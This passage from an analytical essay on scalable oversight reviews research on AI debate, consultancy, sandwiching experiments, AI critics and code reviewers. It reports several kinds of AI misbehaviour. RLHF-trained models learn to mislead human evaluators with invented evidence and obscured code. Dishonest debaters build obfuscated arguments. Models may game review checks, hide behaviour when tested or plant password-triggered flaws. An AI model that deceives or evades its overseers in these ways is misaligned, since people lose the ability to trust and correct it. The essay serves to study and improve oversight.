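The first is length. Their debates continued until the judge was satisfied, so a debater who lied always risked having to defend the lie in another round. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after a single round. This suggests that one round is often too few, although the figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of correct verdicts came after one round.

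The second is that judges could ask questions and tell the debaters what they found unconvincing. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the writers had finished before the judges began.

The third difference is that the judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Parrish and colleagues let their judges search the story, and people who can read the evidence may get little from somebody else's account of it. As a result, Parrish and colleagues were testing whether arguments help a reader who already has the story and the relevant quotations, while Michael and colleagues were testing whether a second advocate helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one. The answer could easily be no in the first case and yes in the second, so the results don't contradict each other.

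Quotations were all that helped in 2022, but the amount of quotation doesn't explain the advantage of debate in the later experiment by Michael and colleagues. Human consultants quoted more than human debaters did, at about 402 characters per round against 362, and judges still did worse with consultants. The choice of quotations might explain the difference, because a dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would expose him and a debate opponent can supply it.

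Michael and colleagues also found that debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

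A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters, which undercut this as evidence that debate doesn't work with AI. They used a newer version of GPT-4, tuned its instructions to win debates, and had it write 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive. Human judges then scored ten points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. The two studies differ in other ways, so the stronger debaters may not explain the whole difference in results. But Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' persuasiveness within their own study, using AI judges, and the judges' accuracy rose with it.

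The GPT-4 result, which came from 87 debates and 76 consultancies, was also too imprecise to show that debate had failed. If we treat these as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 or 13 points. Debate could have helped by 10 points, as it did with human debaters, and still have produced this result by chance. Finding no benefit is weak evidence against a protocol if the experiment would often miss a benefit of the size researchers hoped for.

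A weak model is not an easy condition for debate, because a protocol that uses the model's own ability to help the overseer may fail with a weak model and succeed with a stronger one, at least over some range. The critics' argument is stronger for protocols in which the model's ability only makes supervision harder. The 2025 study of four games gives reason to doubt that debate would keep improving indefinitely, since debate also became less reliable there as the gap in ability between the overseen system and its overseer grew.

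### Training that made models more convincing

In the most cited failure of human oversight, people had no protocol to help them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's ratings. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

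Wen and colleagues tested this with two language models of seven billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different AI models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

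They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. Readers had three minutes and could consult the story, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The table's last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
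|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. Readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being careless.

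The trained models had learned several ways of hiding errors. On the stories, they invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the earlier program passed 58% of the official tests and the later one passed 27%, but the later one fooled the evaluator more easily.

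As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem and the training method worked.

One positive result didn't carry over to new conditions. Researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs on purpose, and had detected the flawed ones almost perfectly by examining the model's internal activity. A similar detector did little better than chance on a model trained for approval. Success against a deception that researchers built themselves may therefore be weak evidence that similar methods will catch errors that arise from ordinary training.

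### A disputed failure

In a 2026 blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's main result. The post was written for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the paper. They wanted to build on the experiment, but noticed that the models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then looked at the code and found two problems with the story task.

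The first was that the language model rarely saw enough of the story to answer the question. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), but the code cut each one to fit a limit of 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed on the others would be right only about 56% or 57% of the time. The language model started at about 52%, so it had almost no room to improve.

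The second problem was that neither reward model was given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The model being trained usually didn't have enough information to determine the answer either, so its persuasiveness was nearly the only thing training could improve.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. This time, both models saw the full story, and a newer language model reasoned in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had ended at around 50%.

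They then put the original restrictions back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the newer model or the written reasoning was enough to remove that part of the original result. They did not have the computing budget to find out which.

According to the blog post, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design, and that the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues hadn't seen the story either. The comparison is weak because those judges had software-checked quotations and an opponent to point out errors. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem, since roughly a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

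The critique by Chandna and colleagues covers only part of the original experiment, since they did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with the task-specific reward model or the training on programming. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. The human results still have some value because readers who had the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the training, so the model had learned a kind of persuasion that worked on people as well as on the reward model.

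The failure on the story task is weak evidence because the task was nearly impossible to pass. If the model can't find the right answer, training on approval won't make it more accurate, whether or not approval is a good training signal. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, as it would be for a success that was almost certain either way.

Even if all its results are correct, the experiment would be evidence against only unaided human judgement, because the evaluators had no AI help. It would be a good starting point for a hard test of protocols that provide such help. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had seldom tested these methods on hard-to-notice errors, and they recommend doing so.

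### When a failure condemns the protocol

An experiment may fail because the protocol is flawed or because the researchers carried it out badly. Suppose the researcher with the 30% estimate sees a 50% chance that an experiment was set up so badly that any protocol would have failed. The chances of passing the easy test then fall by half, from 90% and 70% to 45% and 35%. A failure now lowers her estimate only to about 27%, instead of 12.5%. A pass still raises it to 36%, because halving both chances leaves their ratio the same.

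Doubts about an experiment's quality therefore weaken its failures as evidence much more than its successes, unless the faults could also produce a false success, for example by leaking the answers. This counts against the critics' claim that negative results are more informative in a young field, where researchers are still learning how to run these experiments. Other possible explanations for the failures in the studies above include weak debaters, debates that ended too soon, and a reward that couldn't distinguish truth from persuasion.

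A negative result may also be due to the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one version of its experiment, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have attributed the drop to debate itself.

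Researchers can rule out some of these explanations in advance. They can check that an expert could find the right answer from the information the model and the overseer receive. They can train the debaters to win, give the same debates to several judges, and collect enough verdicts to detect a benefit worth having. If the protocol still fails, poor implementation is a much less likely explanation.

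A failure is more damaging if it gets worse as the parts of the protocol improve. Consultancy with an assigned answer fails this way, since more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would hide it better.

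The mistakes in the debates run by Michael and colleagues looked easier to fix. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistaken verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story, which a better debater might have used. But the dishonest debater would improve too, and the researchers say only further experiments can show which improvement matters more.

Debate has at least one known failure that could also get worse with stronger models. In earlier experiments with physics questions, described by Michael and colleagues, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew reached a wrong conclusion, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Better debaters might find the mistake more often, but they could also build longer arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find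 this a significant problem in their own debates, where a short quotation could often settle a disagreement. It may therefore mainly affect questions that need long chains of reasoning.

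## The reply that the experiments build tools and expose failures early

Sandwiching could be worth doing even if its successes reveal little about superhuman AI. When Cotra proposed the design in 2021, she named three ways in which the work might reduce the long-term risk from AI:

1. Practical know-how and infrastructure. Developers will probably supervise future systems partly through human feedback, and the outcome may depend on details such as how they choose and train raters, word the questions and combine several people's judgements. Researchers who run the experiments learn these details and build software for collecting feedback.
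2. A better position when more capable systems arrive. If developers get the full benefit of each generation of models, people will have better AI help with forecasting, policy and research as they prepare for the next.
3. A chance of finding or verifying a lasting solution. Experiments can test proposals that come from theory. They may also turn up methods that work on real models, even if nobody can prove that they would work on every possible one.

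Only the hope for a lasting solution depends on what a successful experiment proves. A platform for collecting ratings is useful even if the experiment it was built for was a poor test, and an experiment in which raters did no better than before can still show which instructions confused them. Someone who defends sandwiching because it builds tools and exposes failures early can therefore accept most of the critics' argument and still think the experiments are a good use of researchers' time.

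This defence requires results to carry over from one model to the next. If a rating method that helps with this year's model doesn't help with next year's, the know-how will be out of date before anyone needs it. But developers can check whether the method works on the next model when it arrives, as long as somebody can still judge that model's work.

Cotra also hoped that practice would expose serious problems early, while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers had time to study the problems. One example is a system that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Yudkowsky agreed with this passage of her draft, although he thought the overall chance of success was very low. He also strongly agreed that commercial work alone would not cover what she proposed.

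### Whether the benefits would have come anyway

Hubinger objected that the know-how and the better assistants were reasonably likely to come about by default. He also worried that researchers who had to produce a good medical adviser would spend much of their time on problems specific to medicine. He would rather they worked directly on getting GPT-3 to answer truthfully.

Cotra accepted that much of the work would happen eventually even if people worried about long-term risk did not push for it, but she argued that it would start a couple of years later and that less of it would get done. Her example was a 2020 project led by Christiano, which trained a model on people's feedback to summarise Reddit posts. She thought a comparable paper might have taken another year or so without him.

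Building a tool early helps only if someone needs it before it would have arrived anyway. Suppose a tool would arrive in four years by default but in two with extra work, and people are equally likely to first need it badly in any of the next ten years. There is then a 20% chance that the extra work matters. If the need is instead certain to arise within five years, and equally likely in each, the chance is 40%. Cotra likewise thought that speeding up the work would be especially valuable if powerful AI was coming soon.

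She regarded usefulness only as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough task, and thought they should skip polishing the product. If they aimed only to make a model honest, she argued, they might end up correcting errors that anyone could notice. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive but still expected a lot of useless engineering.

She also conceded that impressive demonstrations might attract more investment in AI. She roughly estimated that spending on AI was about a hundred times spending on alignment work of this kind, so a dollar of such work would have to attract about $100 of investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it sped up alignment. She thought that unlikely, but the possibility made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

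Cotra later wrote an essay about how naive safety efforts could end in an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic. She thought carefully designed versions of debate and similar methods could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them through sandwiching. She was treating sandwiching as a test of oversight methods, so the critics' objections apply more directly to this reply than to her argument from know-how.

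### From summaries to code review

AI-written critiques are a good test of the claim about tools, because OpenAI has developed them from an early experiment into a product. In that experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found 50% more of the flaws that human writers had planted in misleading summaries.

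Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model could apparently identify a bad answer without being able to explain its flaws to an overseer. A former colleague of the team wrote in *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* that AI help in noticing subtle problems is a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

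Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

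CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. People who edited its critiques removed some of these. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

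The critic was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors looked at the example again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" examples similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate the critic's usefulness, because the 24% covers only examples it had flagged. There was also no answer key, so some contractors may have accepted incorrect critiques.

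The researchers did not test whether better critiques led to better models, because training one model with the critic's help and another without it would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own into the ratings, which might make training worse.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable successor to CriticGPT to review every change its engineers proposed to its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT saw short pieces of code, while the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. In October 2025, the new reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. By OpenAI's count, developers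 changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

This history supports Cotra's claim about know-how. Maja Trębacz was a lead contributor to the 2024 critic and is the first author of the 2025 account, so some of the experience passed directly from one project to the next. The history also supports Hubinger, because code review has obvious commercial value and companies would probably have built AI reviewers without research on scalable oversight, though perhaps later or with less attention to whether people can rely on them.

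### Errors with known locations

Shared test material is another kind of tool. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long worked answers, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on most of the errors. The datasets cover medical exam questions, graduate-level science, mathematics, Python programming, and a mixed set on law, surgery and Lojban. With these notes, researchers can check whether an overseer who rejects a bad answer found its actual fault or rejected it for some other reason.

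They gave language models two tasks: to say whether an answer (or, in the mixed set, each sentence of one) was correct or flawed, and to name the error. For the first task they reported an F1 score, which is 1 if a judge recognises every correct item and never passes a flawed one. These are the results where they also had human experts to compare:

| Material | Correct or flawed (F1): best model | Experts | Naming the error: best model | Experts |
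|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Experts had no clear lead over the best model on any of these tasks. Their few leads were at most about three points, within the margin of error. They clearly beat every model except OpenAI's o3 only in Lojban. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones have probably narrowed or removed any advantage the experts had left. The human figures are also rough, since the medical one comes from a single clinician.

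The datasets remain useful even though experts can no longer serve as the more capable group. A weak model can act as the overseer and a stronger one as the supervised system, with the notes replacing the experts. The notes can be more reliable than a single expert because several experts may have contributed to them and some of the errors were inserted on purpose.

In one group of Python examples, each argument gives the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with these arguments only 40% of the time, and experts 26%. Most sandwiching experiments have scored only verdicts, so they would count an overseer persuaded by such an argument as a success. Recchia and colleagues caution that the errors in their datasets may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

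### An assistant that misled its users

The first sandwiching experiment exposed two failures that can occur without superhuman AI. Participants confidently accepted some of the assistant's false claims, and the assistant sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the first problem on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. Careful raters had already labelled the sentences. The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict and measured confidence by the share of usable attempts that agreed with it.

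The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI scored 60.5% and the majority vote scored 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it found difficult. They ran ten experiments, with about 72 different people in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw various parts of the AI's output. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

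| People's accuracy | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| With search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. The quotations probably helped even when the verdict was wrong because the AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another version, people read a case for each verdict. They didn't rely too much on this help, but they weren't more accurate either, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

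Accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3% with quotations and a majority vote of people recruited from all the earlier experiments. The gain over unassisted people is fewer than 40 sentences, and some of it may come from practice. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported results, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

The results changed in a third round, when the raters had more practice and people working alone scored 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. A team that stopped after the second round would have recommended a tool that no longer helped in the third. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the help they give as raters improve.

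This is the strongest example here of the benefit Cotra had in mind. The fact-checker's explanations led people to accept its mistakes even though it wasn't deliberately deceptive, and the researchers found a simple change that avoided this for a time. That lesson holds even if the protocol doesn't scale, though the remedy might not, because showing people quotations only helps if they can understand what the quotations imply.

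### Failures that cannot appear early

Researchers detect failures by comparing the overseers' judgements with a more reliable answer, so they miss any error that both contain. If the careful raters in the fact-checking study had trusted the same misleading website as the AI and its users, the researchers would have counted the shared mistake as a success. Such errors are likely to become more common as tasks approach the limits of what experts can judge. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think some subjects, such as moral questions, may already lack them.

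Other failures require abilities that present models lack. An experiment cannot show how people respond to an argument that no expert can follow if no model can yet produce one. A strategic model that recognises tests may also hide its behaviour until it has something to gain.

Cotra acknowledged that the projects she suggested were not designed to uncover treachery of this kind. She expected milder versions to come first, and hoped researchers could look for them where they were most likely. This would work if models start to deceive people before they are good at hiding it. If models develop both abilities at the same time, finding no early examples would not be reassuring. She also thought that a significant part of the risk came from more ordinary failures, which experiments are better suited to finding.

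### False confidence

A tool that works on current models can create a new danger if people stop checking for themselves. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because engineering teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

A clean review is weaker evidence than it looks because they built the reviewer to keep quiet about doubtful findings. Engineers would ignore one that raised too many false alarms, so the developers accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs. They describe the value of reporting a finding as

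P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another ten minutes. Reporting a finding with an 80% chance of being correct saves 41 minutes on average. Reporting one with a 20% chance loses a minute, so the reviewer should leave it out. If the possible bug could cause a disaster, catching it prevents so much harm that even an unlikely finding is worth reporting, but the reviewer must recognise how serious the bug would be.

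Over-reliance can also make rare failures more common while the average improves. Suppose a programming team's code contains 1,000 serious bugs, 950 ordinary and 50 unusual. People who read the code carefully catch 60% of each kind. The AI reviewer catches 80% of the ordinary bugs and none of the unusual ones.

| Who checks the code | Ordinary bugs missed | Unusual bugs missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
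| People only | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| AI reviewer only | 190 | 50 | 240 |
| Both, making independent mistakes | 76 | 20 | 96 |

If people stop reading the code once they have the reviewer, the total number of bugs that get through falls by 40%, so the team has good reason to be pleased with the tool. But the number of unusual ones more than doubles. This increase would matter a great deal if a hostile system had written the bugs, because it would choose the kind the reviewer misses.

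At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the two may share blind spots. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same system, Trębacz also raised the possibility that models learn to game the checks. To look for this, the team compared the reviewer's comments on code from people and from the model. Comments led to changes 53% of the time on human code and 46% on the model's code. The team considered these rates similar and took them as a sign that oversight had not weakened much, but acknowledged that it had no clean direct measure. If the reviewer can't see a bug, it makes no comment, so the bug affects neither percentage.

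The team reports that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But it gives no figures, and the count would miss any bug that nobody has discovered.

Developers could measure over-reliance more directly by reusing the 2024 method. They could insert known bugs into proposed changes, let the AI reviewer miss some, and count how many of those the engineers still catch after a clean review. The result would be approximate, because McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differ considerably from the ones models produce naturally. The method also can't test for kinds of bugs that no one has thought of yet.

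## The reply that the tested mechanisms will carry over

Some defenders of sandwiching expect a protocol that works on today's models to keep working on much better ones, because the reasons it works will still apply. This is a stronger claim than saying that the experiments lead to useful tools, since an AI code reviewer is useful even if nobody can infer anything about superhuman AI from the experiments behind it.

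### Scores and mechanisms

In the first sandwiching experiment, participants scored 18 points higher on MMLU with the assistant than without it. Someone who expects a similar gain with a superhuman assistant is extrapolating the score. To extrapolate the mechanism, researchers have to work out which steps produced the gain and whether each would still happen with a superhuman assistant. For example, the participant who caught an error on the reading task by checking the assistant's evidence had to read better than the model, so this mechanism would fail with a superhuman model.

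The two approaches can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose an AI critic points out 80% of the serious bugs in a program, and human reviewers recognise 90% of those as real. Together they catch 72%. Later, a stronger model writes the program and a stronger critic points out 95% of the bugs, but the reviewers can follow only 40% of its explanations. Together they now catch only 38%. Someone who looked only at the 72% score might have expected it to rise as the critic improved.

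Biologists have the same problem when they apply results from animals to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel recommends comparing the mechanisms in the two populations at the stages where they are likely to differ significantly, a method he calls comparative process tracing. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* quotes his example of aflatoxin B1, a toxin whose carcinogenic effects differ sharply between rats and mice. Scientists trying to learn which animal was the better guide to humans found that all three species first convert the toxin into the same substance. Mice then detoxify that substance extremely well, but rats and humans do not, which makes rats the better guide.

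Steel's method is meant to avoid a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. If scientists must already know how a mechanism works in humans before they can extrapolate from rats, they may no longer need to study rats. Steel answers that they have to compare only some stages of the mechanism, and can tell which ones from what they know about related mechanisms in similar organisms. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* argues that this doesn't escape the circle.

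This circularity is harder to avoid with superhuman AI. Scientists could study how people process aflatoxin, but nobody can yet study how people supervise a system that outperforms every expert. Researchers have to use theory and differences between existing models to judge which steps in the mechanism are likely to change.

*Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review for biologists, describes an influential view that analogies should rest on shared relations, not isolated features. A debate experiment and the oversight of a superhuman system might both involve a human judge and two AI advocates, but that similarity doesn't settle whether the mechanism will carry over. That depends on whether the honest advocate can still show the judge where the other one is wrong.

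### Whether checking stays easier than producing

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, based his case for scalable oversight on the principle that evaluating work is easier than generating it. It is hard to find a bug in a large program, but much easier to confirm one if somebody points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. He thought the principle held in many domains. For example, people can tell who is winning at a sport they play badly, and can choose a smartphone they couldn't build.

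He described tasks in levels. At level one, people can judge the work reliably alone. At level two, they can judge it with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, for example by checking the bugs it reports in a program too large for them to review. At level three, they need an assistant that does level-two work, and so on. If the principle holds up to level two, people could use any alignment research that has no flaws they would recognise if shown them.

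The principle applies better to single flaws than to whole pieces of work. An overseer can confirm a bug by watching the program fail once. She can confirm that a program has no bugs only by ruling out every possible one, or by trusting that the assistant has found them all. Leike acknowledged that an assistant might miss some.

An experiment on this mechanism needs flaws in known places and overseers who could not have done the work themselves. Leike proposed a randomised trial in which researchers add a subtle flaw to an answer to a real question, then show each evaluator either the original or the altered version. Some evaluators have AI help and some don't, and they have to find the flaw if there is one. Researchers know what they changed, so they don't need an expert who can judge the whole answer. Leike considered sandwiching less general because it works only on tasks for which researchers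 have experts they can trust. An audience member warned that evaluators might learn to spot altered text without understanding what was wrong with it.

One trial at one level of difficulty would again give only a score. To support extrapolation, researchers would have to repeat it with tasks increasingly far above the evaluators' ability, and give every evaluator a correct description of the flaw. If evaluators could still confirm the flaw as the tasks got harder, the mechanism would have passed a relevant test. If their accuracy fell steadily, researchers could estimate the level of difficulty at which the mechanism would stop being useful.

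Several things could break the mechanism:

- Some work is easier to produce than to check. Leike gave the example of encryption, since it is much easier to encrypt a message than to break the code. A model might similarly write a program that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password.
- The demonstration of a flaw may be too complicated. Leike agreed that some bugs require an elaborate test case, and people might then need another assistant to check the test case.
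- People may have no good standard for judging the result. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are right.
- The assistant may be unreliable in ways its overseers can't detect. Leike worried that a model could become better than its trainers at recognising which tasks they can check, and do as it liked on the others.

### Whether a false claim is easier to expose than to defend

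Debate relies on a different mechanism. When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, they hoped that, between equally able debaters, exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. The judge would not need to understand the whole argument.

If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, the honest debater says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and the judge has to check only that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a complex change to a piece of software and the other looks for faults. They narrow their disagreement to one function, then to one library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed,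 which a person can look up.

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited time could use such debates to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take too long for anyone to follow. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the mistake.

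An experiment would therefore have to show that a debater with ordinary limits can find a mistake in a long argument, that the judge recognises the mistake, and that both remain true as the debaters improve equally. The experiments on stories provide some evidence about the judge and about stronger debaters, but little about long arguments, because a short quotation could often settle the dispute.

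### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that limited debaters run into a serious problem. They had people debate physics questions under increasingly strict rules, and stopped several ways of cheating, such as giving evasive answers. But they had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, the long arguments described earlier in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

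They explain the idea with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its prime factors. Computers can quickly prove that it has some. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick some number X and argue:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she can only guess which, because if she could always tell, she could find the factors. She has to guess again each time the dishonest debater divides the range in two. This repeated division made debate efficient, but here it halves her chance of having followed one particular mistake with every round, to one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after 20.

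Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will all be true only about once in 1,000 times. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debaters may not know which.

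Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each had around 30 claims before it was even half expanded. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

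They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for a random search to find a mistake, or robust enough to survive unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts often have good reason to trust an answer, such as long experience with similar cases, but can't explain that reason in steps a layperson could check.

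This is a specific reason to doubt that success on short stories will carry over. Better debaters might find more mistakes, but hiding a factor takes much less ability than finding one. An experiment could test for the problem by having the dishonest side build long arguments in this way. In an online discussion of prover-estimator debate, one researcher thought that later scalable oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect it.

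### An opponent who only has to be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in response. The prover breaks a claim into smaller supporting claims. Her opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and says how these probabilities depend on one another. He doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the supporting claims, says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. Human judgement settles the last round. The prover gains if she was right about the direction of his error, and gains more if the error was large.

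Suppose the prover defends a false claim by dividing it into ten supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each supporting claim a 90% chance of being true, but gives the original claim a 0% chance because he knows the ten can't all be true. If the prover picks a supporting claim at random, nine times out of ten it is true and his estimate is off by only 10 points. If she hides the mistake among ten smaller claims in the next round, his error is at most about one point. She earns very little because she can't find a large error in his estimates.

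Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can win in this way on average. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only under two assumptions.

The honest prover must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly on nearly all questions. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion:

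chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance of error in any one part, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study makes the claim wrong at most 20% of the time. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so the same 5% chance of error could make its conclusion wrong half the time.

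If a true argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on every step. The protocol then fails to accept a correct answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider safer than accepting a wrong one. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step, and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

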